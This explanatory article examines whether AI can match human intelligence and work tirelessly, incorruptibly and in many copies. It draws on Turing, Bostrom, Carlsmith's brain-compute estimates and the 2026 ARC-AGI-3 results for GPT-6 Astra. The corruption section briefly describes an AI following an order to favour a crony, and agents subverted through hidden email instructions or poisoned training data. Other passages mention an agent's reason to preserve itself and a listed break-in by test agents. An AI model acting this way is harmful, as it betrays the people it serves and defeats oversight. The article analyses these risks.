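# Whether AI Can Match Human Intelligence and Run Without Fatigue or Corruption

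## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A common argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that engineers can build machines as intelligent as people. Those who make it usually add that such machines will work day and night without tiring, stay free of corruption, and run in thousands or millions of copies at once. Parts of the argument are older than the computer. Today it appears in forecasts of rapid scientific progress, proposals to give AI systems a role in government, and warnings about national security.

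### Five propositions

The claim joins five propositions, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

1. Human-level ability: a machine can do the cognitive work that people can do, at about their standard. Such a system is a human-level AI.
2. Uninterrupted running: the machine keeps working around the clock, with no stops for rest, repairs or loss of power.
3. No fatigue: the quality of the work does not fall because the machine has been at it for a long time.
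4. No corruption: the machine does not misuse its position, outsiders cannot turn it from its task, and its data stay sound.
5. Many copies: large numbers of the same machine can work at the same time.

Running without interruption is different from running without fatigue. A hospital ward stays open day and night, but a nurse at the end of a double shift may be too tired to work well.

Each proposition can hold while the other four fail. Suppose that scientists copied one person's brain into software, and that only one experimental computer could run the copy, for an afternoon before overheating. The copied mind would have human-level ability, but it would also get tired, might take bribes, and would exist only once. A river gauge can record the water level continuously for years, but its readings drift and a neighbour can tamper with it. A hand-cranked adding machine sums the last column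 of the day as accurately as the first, but it stops whenever the clerk does, and the clerk can enter false figures as easily as true ones. A guard dog that refuses food from strangers is hard to corrupt, but it is only one dog, and it tires and sleeps. A crude chatbot can run in ten thousand copies, but each copy crashes every night, slows down as its memory fills, and gives its owner's discount codes to anyone who repeats the request.

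### Where the claim comes from

Tirelessness was the first part of the claim to appear. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler included a treatise on machines in which the machine "needs no slumber, when man must sleep or drop". The examples in that passage are calculating engines and looms, which do one thing each, so the comparison is about stamina and precision, not general intelligence.

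*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is the classic defence of the claim that machines can reach human-level ability. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections. His main technical reason for confidence was universality, meaning that a single digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. He thought people doubted what machines could do because every machine they had seen was built for one narrow purpose and could store very little. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument and proposed waiting and then running the experiment. He predicted that in about fifty years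 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, a modest forecast compared with later versions of the claim. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he did not discuss fatigue or bribery.

Six decades later, Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one. He considered uploads, which are human minds transferred into software, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a mind that engineers design and that need not resemble the human one. People procrastinate, get bored and burn out, but Sotala suggested that the designers of an AGI might leave boredom out. For uploads, he took two remedies from earlier work by Carl Shulman.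 One is to edit the brain state to remove the effects of fatigue. The other is to save a snapshot of the mind while it is rested, delete the running copy when it begins to tire, and start again from the snapshot.

Sotala expects many copies of digital minds for economic reasons. He cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over eighteen years, and a person needs two or three decades before doing productive work. Copying a digital mind would be quick, and the only expense would be access to the hardware that runs it.

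Sotala's argument about corruption is narrower than the popular claim and concerns self-interest. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that large groups cooperate badly because each member's contribution makes a negligible difference to a shared benefit, which gives each a reason to leave the work to others. Evolution gave people their self-interest, but a designer might build minds without any, particularly if many copies existed and losing one did no harm. But Sotala also points out that any agent with a goal has some reason to preserve itself, because it cannot pursue the goal once it no longer exists. He treats most of the advantages as conditional, because copying needs enough hardware and nearly all the others need minds that are easy to understand and modify.

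Sotala's paper also uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from using *n* processors instead of one as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel. He applies it to hardware, but the arithmetic is the same for a team of copies. If nine-tenths of a project can be divided up and the rest must be done in sequence, a million workers finish it just under ten times as fast as one. Sotala also gives the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors usually attempt bigger problems, and the part that grows is the part they can divide. So a million copies might do far more work in total and still not finish any one project much sooner.

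The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of digital advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reprints. Five of the ten items concern hardware and five software. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Microprocessors don't tire after a few hours of work or decay after a few decades, as brains do. Exact copies of software can fill the available hardware, and a "copy clan" with one shared goal would avoid the quarrels of human organisations. A billion copies might also synchronise their databases every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned.

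Bostrom's remark about fatigue compares a brain with a chip, which is fair as a comparison of components. But an employer cares about the whole worker, and a system built from parts that don't fatigue can still do worse work in its tenth hour than in its first. His case for the copy clan rests on the copies sharing a goal. It does not show that the goal is good, or that copies with the same flaw will notice it in each other's work.

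The current version of the claim comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, whose definitions vary, and writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. The computing resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, working separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

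Amodei says he is assuming this definition to ask what would follow from it, but he gives reasons for some parts of it. He bases the number of copies on projected sizes of computing clusters, and the speed on models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He also lists limits on such a workforce, including the pace of laboratory experiments, missing data, and laws. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported his view that such systems might appear within one to two years and might pose the most serious national security threat in a century.

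Incorruptibility has the least support in this history. Amodei treats corruption as a human problem that hampers poor countries, and he hopes AI could make courts more impartial because it can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He does not propose replacing judges or say that nobody could corrupt the system.

### How a present-day system works

Sotala and Bostrom wrote about hypothetical minds that could edit themselves and exchange memories. Most systems in use today are large language models, which are programs that continue a text. How they are built is directly relevant to whether they tire and whether they can be copied.

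A model contains an enormous number of numerical weights, which are set by training and determine how it behaves. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, developers train the model further by rewarding the answers and actions they want. Turing had sketched something similar for a "child machine", in which a reward signal makes the preceding behaviour more likely. He expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, which was a good guess, because developers still cannot predict everything a model will do from its weights and have to test it.

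After training, ordinary use does not change the weights. An operator loads them onto chips and opens sessions. Each running session is called an instance, or copy. Many instances can share one set of weights, so adding another takes more computing capacity but no more training.

An instance works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This text includes the user's request, any documents supplied, and whatever the instance has written so far. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Each new token comes from the distribution *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ; *W*), where *W* is the model's weights and *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the tokens in the window.

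A model by itself produces only text. A harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tools and stores its notes. It turns the model into an agent, a system that acts in steps towards a goal. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The model writes a command to open a file, and the harness runs it and puts the file's contents into the context window. The model then writes a correction, and the harness runs the program's tests and adds any error messages to the window. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or someone stops it.

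The formula shows why people expect such a system never to tire. The weights, *W*, do not change with use, so nothing in them corresponds to the fatigue of a person who has been awake for twenty hours. Given identical text, the model assigns the same probabilities after a year in service as after a minute, apart from small numerical differences between computing runs.

The text, however, changes. An agent's window starts with a short instruction and after several hundred steps may hold long files, abandoned plans, error messages and the agent's own mistaken conclusions. All of this affects what the agent does next, and it may base later steps on an early error. The window is also finite, so a harness on a long job must eventually delete or summarise older material, and a summary can omit a detail that matters later. Fixed weights therefore rule out one cause of decline, but only measurement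 can show whether an agent's work gets worse over a long run.

A harness can start a fresh instance with an empty window. This is much the same remedy as Sotala's rested snapshot and has the same drawback, because the new instance lacks everything the old one found out unless the harness saved it in notes. Amodei distinguishes in a footnote between temporary learning in context and learning through training. Fixed weights provide neither continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, nor the hourly pooling of memories that Bostrom imagined. Instances can exchange files and messages, but each has to fit what it receives into its own window.

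### Three senses of corruption

The word "corruption" covers three different failures, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Corruption in the ordinary sense is abuse of trust, which means using an entrusted position for improper gain, one's own or another's. An official who awards a road contract to a cousin's firm does this. An AI system can also serve someone else's improper gain. If the official's superior tells it to favour the cousin's firm and it complies, the contract is just as corrupt. Many people think machines are immune because they have no family or money, and the mind without self-interest that Sotala imagines would indeed have no use for a bribe, but it could still follow such an instruction.

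Subversion is corruption from outside, in which others turn a system from its task by what they feed it. A caller can subvert a bank clerk by posing as the manager and persuading the clerk to transfer money. An attacker might subvert an AI agent by hiding an instruction in an email that the agent will process, or by planting misleading documents in the model's training data. The trick can work on an honest clerk, so a lack of selfish motives is no protection. The repeatability that Amodei values in a judge is also a weakness here, since a trick that works on one instance will probably work on others with the same weights.

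In the engineering sense, corruption means data corruption, where a stored or computed value is wrong without anyone intending it and without any error message. Computers store numbers as rows of ones and zeros, and a fault that flips a single digit can turn a bank balance of 1,000 into 9,192.

Ordinary mistakes do not fall under any of these headings. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working as designed produces a false statement. Data corruption is an error of functioning. An error of conclusion counts against a machine's ability, and Turing thought that any machine that learns would make some, because learned processes never make a result completely certain.

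### Which cases test which propositions

Ten cases supply evidence on the five propositions, and some bear on more than one.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Arguments over whether human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle | Human-level ability |
| GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, and the dispute over current methods | Human-level ability |
| The Riemann hypothesis proof made with Claude | Human-level ability |
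| Measurements by METR, a testing organisation, of how long a task AI can complete | Human-level ability on longer tasks |
| Long-running agents, and a run of a million steps | No fatigue |
| Shops run by AI agents for weeks and months | No fatigue; no corruption (subversion) |
| Hardware faults and outages | Uninterrupted running; no corruption (data corruption) |
| Albania's AI minister, and experiments with dishonest orders | No corruption (abuse of trust) |
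| Estimates of how many copies could run, and the work of parallel agents | Many copies |
| The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents | Many copies; no corruption |

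## Whether human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle

The main reason to think a machine could reach human-level ability is that a physical system, the human brain, already has it. The brain is about 1.5 kilograms of matter that follows the same physical laws as everything else, and it can prove theorems and write novels.

The fact that the brain is a physical system does not show that a computer can match it. A stomach is a physical system too, and a computer that simulates a stomach digests nothing. But cognitive work is judged by its result, and a simulated calculation gives the actual sum. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that cognition is like calculation in this respect, because an imitation of information processing can be real information processing.

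The usual route from the brain to a computer has three steps, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out in order to reject them:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from moment to moment.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as precisely as anyone likes.

The third step is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing argued that a simple idealised machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical systems in general. The machine in his version is a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can approximate its results, though perhaps far more slowly.

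Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is entirely physical, but they object that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They also point out that a simulation needs a starting state. No one could measure a brain's starting state, because that would mean specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

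Human-level AI doesn't require a particle-by-particle copy of a brain, so the second objection, though a good one against such copying, doesn't rule it out. People keep thinking while their temperature, their blood chemistry and the positions of countless molecules change, so most of that detail can't matter much to the quality of their work. A program that did the same work by a different method would be enough. This raises the questions of how large a computer such a program would need and how anyone would find the program.

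### How much computing the brain does

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer the first question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He assumed that a sufficiently powerful computer could do any cognitive task the brain can do, and asked how powerful it would have to be. He measured computation in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

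His main method counts signals. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse, or spike, travels to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

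Most estimates put the number of synapses in the human brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, much lower than many earlier estimates, some of which assumed about 100. One study he relies on calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by his firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

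The number of operations per spike is harder to estimate. If a spike simply adds a fixed amount to a voltage, one operation is enough. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over milliseconds, and one researcher allotted 40 operations to capture that. Carlsmith uses 100 as a generous upper estimate, which puts the total for synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Modelling the brain also means computing whether each neuron fires. A very simple model of firing, run for every neuron in the brain, needs about 10¹³ operations a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10¹⁷. Several of the experts expected learning to increase the computation required by no more than about a factor of two. Carlsmith therefore keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as his plausible range. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be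 enough, and that the task has a less than ten per cent chance of requiring more than 10²¹.

He used three other methods as checks:

- **Function.** Take a part of the brain whose job engineers can already imitate, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the work of the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest.
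- **Energy.** Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information (Landauer's principle), so the brain's energy budget limits how much erasing it can do. One such calculation gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10²² operations a second.
- **Communication.** Compare how fast signals move around a brain with how fast they move around a computer. AI Impacts arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ in this way, in a calculation that Carlsmith had not vetted.

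All these figures describe what would be enough, and a cleverer design might need far less. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks, but gives little indication of the minimum needed.

The weakest part of Carlsmith's main estimate is its treatment of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Real dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways, whereas a simple model treats them as only passing signals along. When a team led by David Beniaguev trained an artificial network to predict the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron, the network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. For a whole brain that comes to 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, two million times his central figure. Carlsmith replies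 that a smaller network might have done as well, and that the computation needed to predict a system is a poor measure of what the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs.

The estimate also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second even if no spikes arrived. Carlsmith thinks a simulation could avoid this waste. He also admits that his experts were not a random sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured low estimates.

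In 2020 Carlsmith compared his range with Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single Nvidia B200, released in 2024, exceeds his central figure. It performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and more at the 8-bit precision he thinks would be enough.

That does not make the chip equivalent to a brain, even as hardware. Carlsmith's figures leave out memory and data transfer speed, which he warns are often the real bottleneck. A system that stored one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. A B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes, so the system would need more than five hundred of them.

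### Why hardware does not supply the program

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop can run a simple model of 302 neurons. Yet Carlsmith notes that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Researchers lacked the details of what each cell does, which faster chips do not provide.

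Machine learning offers a way around this ignorance, because training finds a program that no engineer knows how to write. But training takes far more computation than running the resulting program. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. His report leaves aside the computation needed for training.

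His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate it in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She used facts about biology to guess how much computation training such a system would take, then estimated when someone could afford it, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

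The lowest biological estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level system is based on a human childhood and early adulthood. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years performs about 10²⁴ operations. But evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so the highest estimate counts the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors' evolutionary history, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates for artificial networks of roughly brain-like size fall between these extremes. They depend heavily on how long the system has to act before it learns whether it did well. A system that gets feedback every few seconds takes much less computation to train than one that must wait months.

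Cotra's median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Both dates are still in the future, so the forecast can't yet be judged, but some of its inputs look too cautious. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that for language models the halving had taken about eight months. Epoch also estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times the figure for thirty years of a human brain. GPT-4 was not a human-level system, which fits Cotra's view, since she gave the childhood comparison little weight.

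Evolution shows that a search with no understanding of intelligence can find it. But that search may have been lucky. Intelligent observers exist only where evolution succeeded in producing them, so we can't tell from our own case how much searching is usually needed.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that finding a program with human-like behaviour by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They do not deny that the brain is physical or that a suitable program exists, but their proof, if correct, would be a serious problem for anyone relying on training to find that program.

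Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the argument and then attacks it. The learning problem, "AI-by-Learning", starts from data that pair situations with human behaviour. For each situation *s* there is a set *B*ₛ of acceptable behaviours out of a larger set *B* of possible ones. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from a distribution 𝒟, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

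Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the success rate of blind guessing, and *n* measures the size of the situations. If two out of ten behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learner is also allowed to fail sometimes. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, which makes the claimed result look so strong, because if meeting this standard is intractable, achieving real human-level ability must be as well.

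The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve a problem that is already known to be intractable. That problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance", concerns strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1. Someone promises that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The reduction then runs as follows:

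1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the right "behaviour". Blind guessing now succeeds half the time.
3. Give examples to the fast method and let it produce a program.
4. Test that program on new examples. If it clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it keeps failing to, none does.
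5. The fast method has now solved an intractable problem, which is impossible. So there is no such method.

Guerzhoy finds fault with the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce their learning problem with 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour in the situations people meet, but in the formal proof 𝒟 can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The strings and labels in the hard problem need not have anything to do with human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those strings, and then the fourth step would no longer work.

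The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce. Computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s, and cryptography depends on it. A well-designed scrambling function is quick to compute, but examples of its output do not help anyone predict the next output. Human behaviour is much more orderly than this. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules.

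Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much, because every line of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that programs learned to classify more than a decade ago. The proof would even show that no program could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One possible repair is to point out that people can follow any algorithm, including scrambling functions, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. But people have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. If the data include the paper, the learner's job is easier because it sees every intermediate step. Without the paper, the learner fails at something no human observer could do either, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

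A successful proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images, for example, have a structure that helps them learn images well. Perhaps no one will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved otherwise. But children learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, so at least one learner with a suitable bias exists.

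### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Carlsmith lists sceptics without answering them, including the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose challenge an earlier step by denying that any program could match the human mind, however long anyone searched for one.

Their argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It covers any system of mathematical rules, *F*, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there is a true statement *G* that *F* cannot prove. Roughly, *G* states that *F* does not prove *G*. In 1961, Lucas used this theorem to argue that no machine can equal a mathematician. If a machine produced exactly the mathematics that some person can prove, its rules would form a system *F* that could not prove its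 own *G*. But the person, Lucas argued, can see that *G* is true, and so can do something that the machine cannot.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and the machine can prove that as well. To conclude that *G* is true, the person would also have to know that *F*, here the complete rules of their own mathematical thinking, never leads to a contradiction. No one has seen those rules, and given how often mathematicians make mistakes, the rules may well be inconsistent. Turing had made a related point in 1950, that people had proved limits for particular machines but had only asserted that the human intellect has none.

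Penrose tried to strengthen the argument from Gödel in two books, and concluded from it that the brain, though physical, uses some undiscovered quantum process that no computer can simulate. That would make the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle false. His position is coherent, and an experiment could in theory support it, but nobody has found such a process, and without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to expect one.

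### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can never obtain the mathematical model that a human-level machine would have to run. Their argument does not rely on Gödel or unknown physics. They call the brain a complex system, meaning one that evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. They think mathematics can describe such systems only in part and for limited purposes. Since a computer can only run a model that somebody has, they conclude that no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

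The technical core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one moment. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single gambler who wins as often as he loses shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, the average across all gamblers is some 130 times the original stake, but the typical gambler has about half a per cent of his stake left, so the average is a very poor predictor of one person's future.

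They say that machine learning has the same problem. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but the theory guarantees good results on new examples only if those come from the same distribution. That condition fails for human conversation and surroundings, which keep changing, so a model with an excellent record is not guaranteed to keep doing well.

That last statement is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and people have no guarantee either. Rapaport, who reviewed the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case, asks why a machine should need a perfect model of the world when people get by with partial ones. Human drivers cannot predict traffic exactly, and a self-driving car would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. He adds that a mind that considered everything would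 be too overwhelmed to act, so intelligence may depend partly on leaving things out.

Rapaport also distinguishes between what no known mathematics can do and what no mathematics could ever do. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, but their conclusion requires that none ever could. Rapaport compares them to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and concludes that nobody can get there. They support the stronger claim with the opinions of eminent physicists, not with a proof of impossibility like Turing's. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction.

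Their position has a further difficulty. They define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and they say that the human brain has this ability and is nothing but matter. So matter can have the ability, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of anything. Engineers who train a network do not write down a model of intelligence in advance either. The engineers may fail where evolution succeeded, but the lack of equations for the brain cannot be the reason.

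In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating the brain may be possible in principle, but they see obtaining the model as the obstacle. They also predict that machines will fail tests that developers constantly renew and keep out of the training data, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text they have never seen. Taken literally, this claim is already false, since almost any paragraph-long request is a new sequence, and language models answer such requests all the time. A more generous reading is that machines cannot solve new kinds of problems, which researchers can test by giving them such problems.

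## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over whether current methods are enough

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the beginning of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and promised another 400,000 chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

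Huang sells the chips that such systems run on, and TechSpot (2026) noted that he had already declared the arrival of AGI once that year. The AGI Society, a research association, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. Their statements are weak evidence for human-level ability. Outside testers provided better evidence by giving Astra unfamiliar problems of the kind Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail.

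### A test made of unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, a collection of small computer games that measures how efficiently a person or a machine learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which makes book knowledge nearly useless. The foundation keeps the games it uses for scoring private.

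A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it completes, the score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the machine took, with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones. A program that tries every button until something works will therefore score close to zero even if it wins.

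To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The often repeated statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that an ordinary person could finish them all. The baseline for each level also counts only the people who completed it, so a machine that matches the baseline does better than the average participant.

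When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation argued then that models could reason well only in fields where they already had plenty of knowledge and where training could provide an exact check on their answers. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the more favourable conditions, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for each game to note where things were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

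This result counts heavily against the view that language models cannot handle new kinds of problems. The most serious doubt is that Astra may have trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate thousands of them, solve them and train on the solutions, which makes the test problems less new to the model. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but outsiders cannot inspect everything that went into Astra's training.

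Even if Astra fully earned its score, the games cover a narrow range of work. They always respond the same way to the same action and have a definite end, whereas a manager or doctor often has to decide what the goal should be. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is AGI.

### Why one model got two scores

The two scores come from the same model weights run in different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gives the model the current game state and the notes it chose to write earlier, but discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning between requests, and it compresses the older part of the conversation when it gets too long.

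ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much working-out the model does before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort but a good memory scores 34 points higher than Astra at full effort with a poor one. In the Standard harness, the model must rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes at every turn, and more effort helps it do so, although "none" oddly beats "low". Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible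 reply, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning from move to move and compressed old material. So a large part of what had looked like poor intelligence was poor memory.

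The higher score is hard to dismiss as cheating, since the human players also kept their train of thought. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and only that harness allows fair comparisons between companies. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times Sol's score.

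Neither harness changes Astra's weights, so the model loses what it learned about a game when its context is cleared. The people in San Francisco played about nine games each and could get better at such games during the session.

### Standards for "as smart as humans"

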